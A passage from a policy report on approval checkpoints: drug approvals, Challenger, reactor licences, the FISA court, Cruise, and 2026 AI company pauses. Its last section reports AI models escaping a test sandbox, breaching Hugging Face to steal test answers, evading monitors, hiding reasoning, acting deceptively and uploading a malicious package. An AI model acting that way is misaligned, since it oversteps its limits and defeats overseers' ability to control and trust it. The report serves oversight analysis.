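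There is less evidence on faster withdrawal. The first drug to test the new rules was Pepaxto, which the FDA approved in February 2021. Within months, a trial suggested that patients who took it were dying sooner. The maker stopped selling it in the United States that autumn but later decided to defend the approval. The FDA proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it about seven months later, in February 2024. Makena had taken 30 months under the old rules, but Avastin had taken only 11, and Pepaxto's maker had no American sales left to protect. In 2022, the European regulator had fully authorized the same drug for a somewhat different group of patients.

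The reform has not led to a wave of withdrawals, and no cancer approval on the FDA's list was withdrawn between late November 2024 and April 2026. Companies may be bringing better drugs, or the review that began around 2020 may have cleared the backlog, as the first round of American state sunset reviews seems to have done. Late trials are still common. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* reports that in August 2025, 18 of the 67 American cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation had passed the deadline for their confirmatory trials. The law allows the FDA to act more quickly in such cases, but someone at the agency still has to start the process.

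### Whether the annual lapse led to more refusals

In the United States, 19% of cancer approvals have ended, compared with 8% of the recent European ones, but this is weak evidence that the American default of continuing is stricter than the European default of lapsing. The American approvals are older on average, so they have had more time to fail. Comparing only cancer approvals from 2018 to 2022 removes much of the gap. At least 14% of the American ones had ended by March 2025 (12 on the FDA's list, out of at most 83 in Liu's study), compared with 8% of the European ones (2 of 24). With so few European cases, that difference could easily be due to chance.

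The two systems' withdrawal counts also measure different things, because the FDA grants accelerated approval for each use of a drug, while the EU usually grants a conditional authorization to a whole new medicine. A company that gives up a European authorization typically has to take the medicine off the market, so it has more reason to resist withdrawal. This may be why voluntary withdrawals are so much more common in the United States.

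Europe has ended a larger share of its conditional approvals against the company's wishes than the United States has. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction of new medicines* (Maksimova, van Thiel and colleagues, 2024) counts 89 conditional authorizations up to the end of 2023. The Commission has ended at least five of these because the evidence was disappointing: Lartruvo for a rare cancer in 2019, Adakveo for sickle cell disease and Blenrep for multiple myeloma in 2023, Ocaliva for a liver disease in 2024, and Translarna in 2025. That is about 6%. In the United States, three of some 300 accelerated approvals, or 1%, have ended in forced withdrawal.

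The annual expiry of conditional approvals explains little of this. The European Commission ended the approvals of Lartruvo, Adakveo and Ocaliva through a special review that it can open at any time, which resembles active withdrawal in the United States. Only the approvals of Blenrep and Translarna ended because the Commission refused to renew them.

The 26 cancer medicines studied by Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues had together come due for renewal about 73 times by March 2025, an estimate based on the dates the paper lists. The Commission refused renewal once. The EMA's committee was far stricter at the first decision, turning down 22 of the 52 medicines it considered for conditional authorization in the scheme's first ten years (42%). Some drop in the refusal rate is expected at renewal, because the committee had already screened out the weakest medicines. One refusal in 73 does not by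 itself prove rubber-stamping, since most of the confirming trials had not yet produced a reason to refuse.

Fourteen of the 26 medicines were still conditional in March 2025, and four of those (29%) had passed the original due date for the last study required of their makers. That is almost the same as the 27% of pending American drugs with late trials. One of the four, the lung cancer drug sotorasib, was two years past its date. The European regulation makes such delays easy, because the committee may change the deadlines at each annual renewal. If evidence is missing, the committee can give the company more time while the authorization continues. Companies sometimes have good reasons for a delay, such as too few patients with a rare disease, but for patients the effect resembles the American default.

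Earlier studies of European delays seem to conflict, but both could be right. Companies took on 87 obligations in the scheme's first ten years, nearly all of them to submit study results. The EMA reported that only 11 had their deadlines extended by more than a year, while *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* cites delays or discrepancies in more than a third of conditional approvals. Each medicine came with about three obligations on average, and if each obligation has a one in eight chance of a long delay, about a third of medicines will have at least one.

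The fairest comparison would follow the same drug under both rules, but few drugs allow it. Cramer and colleagues found that nine of the 23 cancer uses withdrawn in the United States by April 2023 were still authorized in Europe. *Continued cancer drug approvals in Japan and Europe after market withdrawal* (2024) matched the uses slightly differently and found that ten of the 12 that companies had also submitted in Europe were still approved there. This suggests that European regulators accepted weaker evidence or judged the same evidence differently. It is weak evidence about the effect of the annual lapse, because several of these drugs, including Avastin, had full European authorizations that did not need yearly renewal.

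Lartruvo and Blenrep both had provisional approval in the US and the EU. After Lartruvo's confirmatory trial failed in January 2019, the European Commission revoked its authorization in July, seven months before the American approval formally ended. Blenrep's maker, GSK, gave up the American approval in February 2023 at the FDA's request but contested the EU's refusal to renew, and the European authorization lasted until December. Europe was therefore faster than the US when it actively withdrew an authorization and slower when it relied on the annual renewal. Two drugs are too few to establish a pattern, but nothing in the larger counts contradicts this one.

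A refusal can also be temporary. AACR's *FDA Approvals in Oncology* reports that the FDA approved Blenrep again in late 2025, this time in combination with other drugs, after a new trial showed that the combination was better than standard treatment. An approver who refuses a lab's request can likewise say what new evidence would justify another application.

Japan has a stricter rule for regenerative medicines, such as treatments made from living cells. A conditional approval there lasts a fixed number of years, up to seven, and ends automatically unless the company wins full approval by then. Two of the first four products failed to win full approval in 2024. A government panel found too little evidence that HeartSheet, a patch of muscle cells for failing hearts, worked, and the maker of Collategene, a gene therapy for poor circulation in the legs, withdrew its application. Four products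 are far too few for a reliable rate, and these treatments may have been weaker than European cancer drugs to begin with. Regulators had also extended HeartSheet's original five-year limit by three years because the company was slow to recruit patients. But the company had to obtain that extension before its time ran out, whereas a European company that has filed its renewal on time can keep selling while it waits for a decision.

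## Licences, waivers and launch reviews in other high-risk fields

Drug regulators can usually wait for a trial to show whether they were right, but people who approve rocket launches, reactor licences, secret wiretaps or driverless taxis rarely get such clear evidence, and some have to decide overnight. Investigators have examined some of these decisions in enough detail to show what the approvers knew at the time.

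### The launch constraint on Challenger's boosters

The space shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters came in segments, and pairs of rubber O-rings, the second a backup to the first, kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. By the end of 1982, NASA had accepted that the backup might not seal once pressure bent the joint. In March 1983, a week before the next launch, NASA waived its rule requiring a backup and kept flying.

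In June 1985, engineers took apart a space shuttle booster that had flown in April. The first O-ring in one nozzle joint had never sealed. Gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the maximum predicted by earlier analysis, and had begun to erode the second O-ring. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a problem this serious counted as a constraint until engineers had fixed it or had good reason to think it would not happen on the next flight.

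Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) found that the senior officials responsible for launches knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Mulloy testified that a constraint obliged him to "address" the problem at each flight's review, which he could do with a presentation showing that the latest damage was within past experience. Brian Russell, an engineer at the booster manufacturer Morton Thiokol, thought a constraint meant that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

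The constraint eventually disappeared from the records. In December 1985 Marshall wanted to clear old problems off its list, and Thiokol asked to close this one even though its engineers were still looking for a fix. Asked why, Russell told the Rogers Commission, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy called an error. Challenger launched five days later with no waiver on file.

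The constraint was also too narrow. Mulloy had applied it to the nozzle joint, but Challenger's fatal leak was in a field joint, which workers assembled at the launch site. Gas had also got past the first ring in field joints a year earlier, but Mulloy had not imposed a constraint then because he believed those rings did eventually seal. If the hypothetical lab suspends one kind of experiment because its agents got around a monitor, it should check whether it uses the same monitor for other kinds.

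### Proving that a launch is unsafe

The evening before the launch, forecasters expected 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. Cold stiffened the rings, and in a bench test at 50°F a squeezed ring had not sprung back into contact after ten minutes. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that NASA might have to wait until April.

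Thiokol's managers left the conference call for half an hour. One of them asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then recommended launching. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

Lund said afterwards that Thiokol had always had to defend its readiness to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it because they had no flight data from such cold weather. Under the usual burden of proof, that lack of data would have been a reason to wait. No one had changed the written rule, and Lund said he noticed the reversal only several days later.

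The engineers also had better evidence than they realised. The managers had looked only at flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights. Rings had suffered heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. The Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the data, which exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but anyone could have plotted the same points that night. A lab's approver likewise needs records of ordinary runs as well as incident reports.

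### Misconduct or habit

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk, apparently because they "got away with it last time". The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case because it looked like misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she recounts that she changed her mind after she found, in an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, that many apparent violations had followed the rules. A waiver, for example, was a signed exception that a manager could grant after an extra engineering review.

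Vaughan calls this pattern the normalization of deviance. When engineers found unexpected damage, they treated it as a warning, analysed it, concluded that the risk was acceptable and set a limit for it. The next successful flight became a precedent for accepting similar damage. Some of the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had produced the earlier analyses. Senior reviewers couldn't easily notice the drift, because thick packets of charts were condensed to a couple of pages before reaching them. After the coldest flight before Challenger, an 18-page briefing on the O-rings was reduced to a single page that did not mention temperature.

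*Review of The Challenger Launch Decision* (Meiksins, 1997) finds most of this persuasive but objects that Vaughan's case against misconduct too often amounts to insisting that people followed the rules. It also notes that she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than she allows. The Commission's evidence supports both objections. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the shuttle programme's managers, and Marshall didn't. In a 1985 memo, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote of his "honest and very real fear" of losing a flight. That is hard to read as jargon, even if "catastrophe", which he also used in the memo, was just a standard NASA category, as Vaughan argues.

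Even if some people did break rules, habit is the more worrying explanation for anyone designing a checkpoint, because it can affect careful and honest approvers. Mulloy could both impose the constraint and lift it, so each time he granted a waiver he also defended his previous one, which can lead to escalation of commitment. He also compared new damage with earlier damage, although the original design allowed for none. If a lab's safety case assumes that agents never get around the monitor, and they do so twice in one quarter and three times in the next, the approver should compare the three with zero rather than with two.

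NASA redesigned the joint after the accident, but similar habits returned. In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers had grown used to foam coming loose and would not get the pictures without proof of danger, even though the pictures might have provided that proof. The damaged wing failed on re-entry, and seven more people died. Vaughan worked with the board that investigated the accident. At a NASA lunch after the board's report came out, a woman told her in tears, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

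### Reactor licences that almost always get renewed

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses power reactors for up to 40 years and can then extend the licence by 20 years at a time. This is a default-off authorization with a very long term. NRC's *Reactor License Renewal* attributes the 40-year term to economic and antitrust considerations rather than safety, though it adds that engineers may have designed some parts to last 40 years.

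By about 2020, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had renewed the licences of some 88 of the country's 96 reactors, according to the trade magazine POWER. The commission has never refused a renewal after a full review, which could mean that it is lenient or that weak applications never get that far.

A nuclear plant's bid for licence renewal can fail or be delayed without counting as a refusal by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Owners decide whether to apply, and an application costs millions of dollars. Around 1990 the owner of Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts volunteered it as a test case for renewal. The preparations raised doubts about whether radiation had made the reactor's steel vessel brittle, and in 1992 the owner closed the plant rather than pay to settle the question. The owner of Crystal River in Florida withdrew its application in 2013, after a botched repair had cracked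 the containment building. In 2005 the NRC sent back an application for Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania as inadequate, but the owner filed a better one two years later and got its renewal.

Some owners also closed reactors they had permission to keep running. According to NRC figures, 58 reactors had run past their original 40 years by January 2022, and eight of those had since closed. A ninth reactor with a renewed licence closed before it reached 40. Cheap natural gas and repair costs contributed more to these closures than regulators did.

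There is also evidence of leniency. In 2007 the NRC's inspector general audited the renewal programme and found that staff reports often repeated the owner's application almost word for word, without showing what the staff had checked independently. The staff may have done the checks without recording them, but an outsider could not have known. The review is also limited to the ageing of long-lived parts and the effects on the environment. It leaves out subjects such as emergency planning, which the NRC supervises continuously, so opponents of a renewal can't use the review to raise many of their strongest objections.

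The narrow scope is easier to defend because the NRC has inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down at any time. In 1987 it shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The expiry date is therefore a secondary safeguard for reactors, and an AI lab that copied the renewal process without the daily inspection would lack the main one.

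A reactor can also keep running after its licence's expiry date. If the owner applies for renewal at least five years before that date, the old licence stays valid until the NRC decides, as with a European drug authorization. Indian Point 2, near New York City, ran for five years past its 2013 expiry date while the state government fought the renewal. In August 2012 the NRC stopped issuing renewals because a court had struck down parts of its rule on nuclear waste, and it resumed with the Limerick plant, according to Enerdata's *US NRC resumes nuclear plant license renewal*. The pause lasted about two years, and reactors with pending applications kept running.

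Applying early lets the NRC reverse a renewal decision without shutting the plant down. The first three plants to seek a second renewal, which extends a licence from 60 years to 80, waited between 20 and 31 months for a decision, according to dates listed by the industry body NEI. In February 2022 the agency's commissioners ruled that the environmental reviews for two of them, Turkey Point and Peach Bottom, had been inadequate, and cut 20 years from their licences until staff had redone the reviews properly. Neither plant had to stop, because both still had about a decade left on their first renewals.

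Reviews are getting faster. The NRC's *License Renewal Roadmap* describes staff streamlining the environmental review, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to decide renewals within a year. Experienced reviewers may well manage that without lowering the standard. But no weak application whose owner refused to withdraw it has yet reached a final decision, so the NRC's record doesn't show how it would handle one.

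### A court that says yes 99% of the time

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court hears US government requests to spy on suspected foreign agents inside the country. It meets in secret, usually with only the government present. Between 1979 and 2012 it approved roughly 34,000 applications and denied 11, which led many critics to call it a rubber stamp.

In 2013 the court's presiding judge, Reggie Walton, answered that those totals, which counted only final applications, leave out most of the court's work. Walton (2013) described the procedure to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The government submits a draft at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A staff lawyer questions the government about it, often by telephone, and writes an analysis of the draft's weaknesses for the judge. The judge then indicates the likely ruling, and the government can add facts, accept conditions, ask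 for a hearing or drop the request.

Walton's staff had just started counting the changes. From July to September 2013, 24.4% of matters involved substantive changes, not including corrected typing errors, after the court asked questions or took action. Walton acknowledged that deciding whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it could be a "judgment call".

The law professor Stephen Vladeck told CIO that the number was "practically useless" without knowing what kind of changes the court had demanded. A request for one more paragraph about a suspect and a refusal to allow half of the surveillance would each add one to the count. Texas Public Radio (2013) pointed out that Walton's letter could also support a different criticism, since court staff sometimes met government lawyers two or three times a week. Frequent contact lets the staff improve an application, but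 it could also make them think like the applicants.

Better statistics became available after Congress required the courts to publish them from 2015. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, including drafts that the government later dropped. It modified 391 (24%), denied 50 in part and denied 26 (1.6%) completely. The share of modified applications almost exactly matches Walton's figure. The rate of complete denial was about 50 times the historical rate, but the new way of counting probably accounts for much of the difference. Walton also noted that judges hearing ordinary criminal wiretap requests had turned down only five of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012. The surveillance court isn't unusually generous by comparison, though both kinds of court may be too generous.

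The court's worst known failure occurred because the government left information out of its applications. In October 2016 the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The order lasted about 90 days, and the court renewed it three times, with a different judge signing each order. In January 2017 the FBI interviewed the main source behind some of its evidence, who cast doubt on that evidence, but the FBI did not tell the court. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions across the four applications, and the department later conceded that at least the last two orders had lacked a proper basis.

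So short terms, new approvers and a written file were not enough. Walton wrote that the court keeps its lawyers' analyses and its judges' notes for whoever considers a renewal, a sensible practice for any lab that changes approvers. But the judges in the Page case inherited a file written by the applicant, and no one taking part had a reason to dispute it. The inspector general later checked 29 other applications and found problems with the supporting records for all of them. The Justice Department reported that only two of the errors in those 29 were material, so most of the problems were probably sloppiness, but the court had no independent way to tell which errors were material.

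### The suspension of Cruise

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco under permits from two state agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) judged whether the cars were safe, and the Public Utilities Commission decided whether Cruise could charge passengers. On 10 August 2023 the utilities commission voted 3 to 1 to allow paid rides at all hours across the city, although the fire department had complained that driverless cars got in its way. Eight days later, after several incidents including a collision with a fire engine, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

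On 2 October a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, effective immediately and with no end date.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented what happened. It said Cruise had first shown the agency video that ended before the dragging, and that it received the full video only on 13 October. Cruise replied that it had shown everything. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play the full video over a bad internet connection, and that none of them had told the officials about the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident with another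 regulator.

One accident in several million miles is weak evidence about whether a driverless taxi is more dangerous than a human driver, but it can reveal a fault that every car shares. Cruise's software had mistaken the collision for a side impact and responded by pulling over, and in November the company recalled all 950 of its cars to fix this. Copies of an AI agent also share faults, so a lab that catches one copy evading a monitor has learned something about all of them.

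The suspension had little effect on California, because most people in San Francisco didn't use Cruise and its competitor Waymo kept operating. It severely damaged Cruise, which stopped driverless operations across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned that November, and General Motors ended the taxi business in December 2024. The DMV had told Cruise what it would have to do to get the permits back, but Cruise never regained them.

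### Burden of proof and the cost of refusing

| Case | Who decided | Who had to prove what | Cost of refusing | Changes before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | One manager waived the constraint; senior officials approved the launch without knowing of it | Thiokol had to show readiness, until its engineers had to show danger | A short delay, but perhaps also a lasting limit on winter launches | Thiokol reversed its advice; the joint stayed the same |
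| Reactor renewal | A federal regulator | The owner has to show that it can manage ageing | A large source of power, but usually years later | Owners often add inspections or repairs, or never apply |
| Surveillance court | One judge, usually hearing only the government | The government has to justify each request | Possibly missing a threat | About a quarter change substantively |
| Cruise | A state agency | The agency needed grounds to suspend; Cruise then had to earn the permits back | Little for the state, enormous for Cruise | The DMV had the fleet halved before the accident |

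In the first three cases, the written rules put the burden of proof on the applicant, yet applicants usually won approval. The DMV had to justify its action and still ended the permission. This suggests that an approver's independence and the consequences of refusing matter more than the formal burden of proof, but the comparison isn't fair because the DMV was reacting to a badly injured woman and a video, while the others had to act on a forecast. The NRC also acted firmly when it learned of sleeping operators. Regulators may find it easier to stop something after a visible failure than to refuse it beforehand.

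That would be a problem for AI R&D automation, where the first visible failure could be irreversible. It is a good reason to treat small failures as grounds for suspension, as the DMV did with a fault that had injured one person, and to penalise concealment separately. The DMV could act on Cruise's missing video without settling how safe the cars were, and a lab could likewise suspend a team's permission for withholding logs.

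The Challenger case suggests that approvers don't always refuse when refusing would cause little disruption. Waiting for warmer weather might have delayed the launch by only a few days. Mulloy's stated worry was that the engineers' argument implied a 53°F minimum for launches, which could have kept the shuttle on the ground for much of the winter. An approver in a lab may resist a sound objection to one experiment for the same reason, if accepting it seems to rule out 50 others. The approver could stop the one experiment that day and decide on a general rule later.

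## What AI companies did when they reached their own checkpoints

In 2026 several AI models approached, and some reached, the levels at which their developers had promised to stop or add safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic paused training, held models back and rewrote some of their own rules. These episodes are the most direct evidence on whether a checkpoint inside an AI company leads to a real decision, although most of what is known about them comes from the companies.

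### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one. The models escaped from a locked-down test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model was Critical for cybersecurity if it could exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a goal. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level covered cybersecurity as well as self-improvement.

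Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* that several critics thought the models had already crossed the threshold. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said a plain reading of the rule supported this view. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed the rating. OpenAI did not answer that question, but a spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review with outside advisers.

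Johnson acknowledged that OpenAI had room to disagree, because the flaws involved in the breach may not have included the most severe kind. The other test for a Critical rating doesn't mention severity, but it's debatable whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target. These ambiguities gave OpenAI time, because the halt depended on OpenAI's own rating.

A similar dispute arose in February. Critics said OpenAI had omitted safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for heavy internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only to models that could also work alone for long periods, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not been shown to do. The models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked alone for days.

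OpenAI later disclosed that before the breach it had not monitored all the training runs and internal uses in which models had tools. It also concluded from tests after the breach that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. The public products therefore had stronger safeguards than the models its own researchers were using.

After the breach, OpenAI did much of what the critics wanted but did not agree that its framework required it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a limited way to execute code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models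 intended for release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

### Four weeks with Astra

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking skills in Astra, an unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this on a few days of internal tests and expert judgement. The company had required proof that the model was safe rather than proof that it was dangerous, as a default-off rule does. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI had prepared similar precautions that June.

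The framework called for a halt to development, but OpenAI stopped only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. The next day, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said when that run would resume. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, declared Astra Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September.

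By the time of the formal rating, the biggest run had already resumed and the release was two days away. Any effect the framework had came from the weaker finding of 7 August. OpenAI may have acted early and had its safeguards ready by the time it was sure, or it may have delayed the rating until a halt would not set it back.

The test results slightly favour the first explanation. OpenAI reported that Astra had broken into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Irregular, an outside security company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. A company determined to avoid the Critical rating could have relied on Irregular's result.

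The decision to restart the big run is harder to judge. OpenAI had said it wanted more evidence of alignment first, but did not publish how much would be enough. It later wrote that the run resumed once new safety and security requirements were in place. That may be a complete explanation, but an outsider could not have used it to predict whether the run would restart in August or December.

OpenAI was more precise about alerts during training. If its monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. Pausing is the default, so nobody has to prove that the model is misbehaving. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

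The evidence for releasing Astra was mixed. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face breach, that contained tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after them in 56% of trials, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to commit sabotage, it sometimes evaded the internal monitors. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

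OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient. A reasonable approver could have agreed, since Astra seemed to misbehave less and OpenAI had disclosed the weakness in its monitoring. It is less clear how independent the reviewers were. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

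### One model shelved, the next released

The clearest refusal was OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September, three and a half weeks after the release of the earlier Astra model. Saachi Jain, a safety chief at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorized tasks.

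The decision seems to have followed the evidence, so this does not look like rubber-stamping. Astra did well in the alignment tests and passed, while its successor did worse and failed. OpenAI had also begun in August to require stronger evidence of alignment, so the breach may have led to a stricter standard that then stopped a model. But two models are a small sample, and OpenAI both ran the tests and set the standard.

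OpenAI also gave up fairly little by refusing to release GPT-6.1. It had a new flagship on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about seven weeks after the report. Its approvers would have found it harder to refuse on the same test results if GPT-6.1 had been the company's only answer to a rival's better model. The refusal was also about release, and an unreleased model can still do research inside the company.

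OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting its framework. It told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. That is believable, because Astra had raised the same problem separately. But OpenAI's own account gives the breach as the first of the two developments that prompted the changes.

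OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, describes moving training and testing into offline environments. The company then had its strongest models attack these defences, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. In November OpenAI set out its safeguards for three stages: research, internal deployment and public release. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

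The new rule most relevant to automated research is OpenAI's requirement that Astra pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. OpenAI then restricted Astra's use for a period before making Astra models more widely available internally as coding agents. The evaluation was a decision checkpoint because it could block a model's use before the model started to work on its successors. OpenAI introduced it because of Astra's hacking skills and its ability to act on its own, so a model that is equally good at research but worse at hacking might not have to pass it.

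### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The promise did not depend on what competitors did.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that made the promise conditional. If the company leads its competitors, it must delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but it doesn't have to keep waiting once it loses the lead. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that it would help nobody for the company to stop while others continued. The Next Web describes the change as weakening Anthropic's safety pledge.

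Kaplan's argument is the one in Conitzer's model, where holding back gains nothing once a rival has started. It may be right, but the company could have raised it in 2023, when it made the promise. By 2026, keeping the promise meant giving up much more. An approver inside a lab may likewise find a strict rule easy to sign while it forbids nothing anyone wants to do.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which did so well on the company's automated tests of research ability that Anthropic could no longer use them to show it was below the threshold for AI R&D automation. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. They knew the work well, but their employer's release depended on the answer.

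In April Anthropic withheld its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was much better at hacking. The company said its scaling policy had not required this decision. It gave selected organizations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The export controls that followed that month were the government's decision.

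The most prominent case of a company holding back a model in early 2026 was Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, which did not come from a written threshold. Anthropic's judgement seems to have been reasonable, since a later review by Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Bodkin and colleagues point out that Anthropic still used Mythos internally.

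### Two pauses at Anthropic

After OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic reported that its own models had also broken into real systems during tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic had switched off the models' usual hacking safeguards for the tests. The company then paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, Nolan (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

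During the pause, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and assigned its pretraining researchers to build safeguards. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This resembles a default-off authorization because normal work stayed paused until the teams met a condition. It also gave the people who most wanted to resume a reason to finish the security work. When an agent permission ends, a lab could likewise require the research team to fix the monitoring before it gets its larger budget back.

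In the second pause, Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next Claude model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. Dario Amodei wrote in his November essay that no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. Moving these staff may matter more than the six-week delay, which Lifland estimates gains only a few days.

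Anthropic appears to have chosen this delay without a rule requiring it. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Companies often cite competitive pressure as a reason not to stop, but this rise doesn't support the idea that investors punish every delay. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, though, and other news may have moved the price.

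### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind sets warning levels below its actual thresholds so that it has time to prepare. In its 2025 tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level for help with cyberattacks. DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the threshold and kept it available, but said it would test more often and speed up work on safeguards.

That is how an early warning should work if the threshold is some way off, but it also means the episode shows little about what DeepMind would do at the threshold itself. DeepMind's reporting was less reassuring, because the company opened an experimental version of the model to the public in March, about three weeks before it published its first safety report on the model.

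### Whether the rule or an incident caused the decision

| Episode in 2026 | What prompted it | What the company did | For how long | Whether a written rule required it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tests of hacking ability | Limited access to selected organizations | About two months, until a similar model went on sale | No, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI after the breach | An incident | Paused some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Critics said yes; OpenAI did not answer |
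| GPT-6 Astra | Tests of hacking ability | Paused work that fell short on security, and delayed release | Just under four weeks | Yes, but the rule promised a fuller halt |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Incidents | Paused some training and reassigned staff | Several weeks | Apparently not |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Alignment tests | Shelved the model | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 instead | It failed company standards |
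| Anthropic's next model | A decision to raise standards | Delayed pretraining | At least six weeks | Apparently not |

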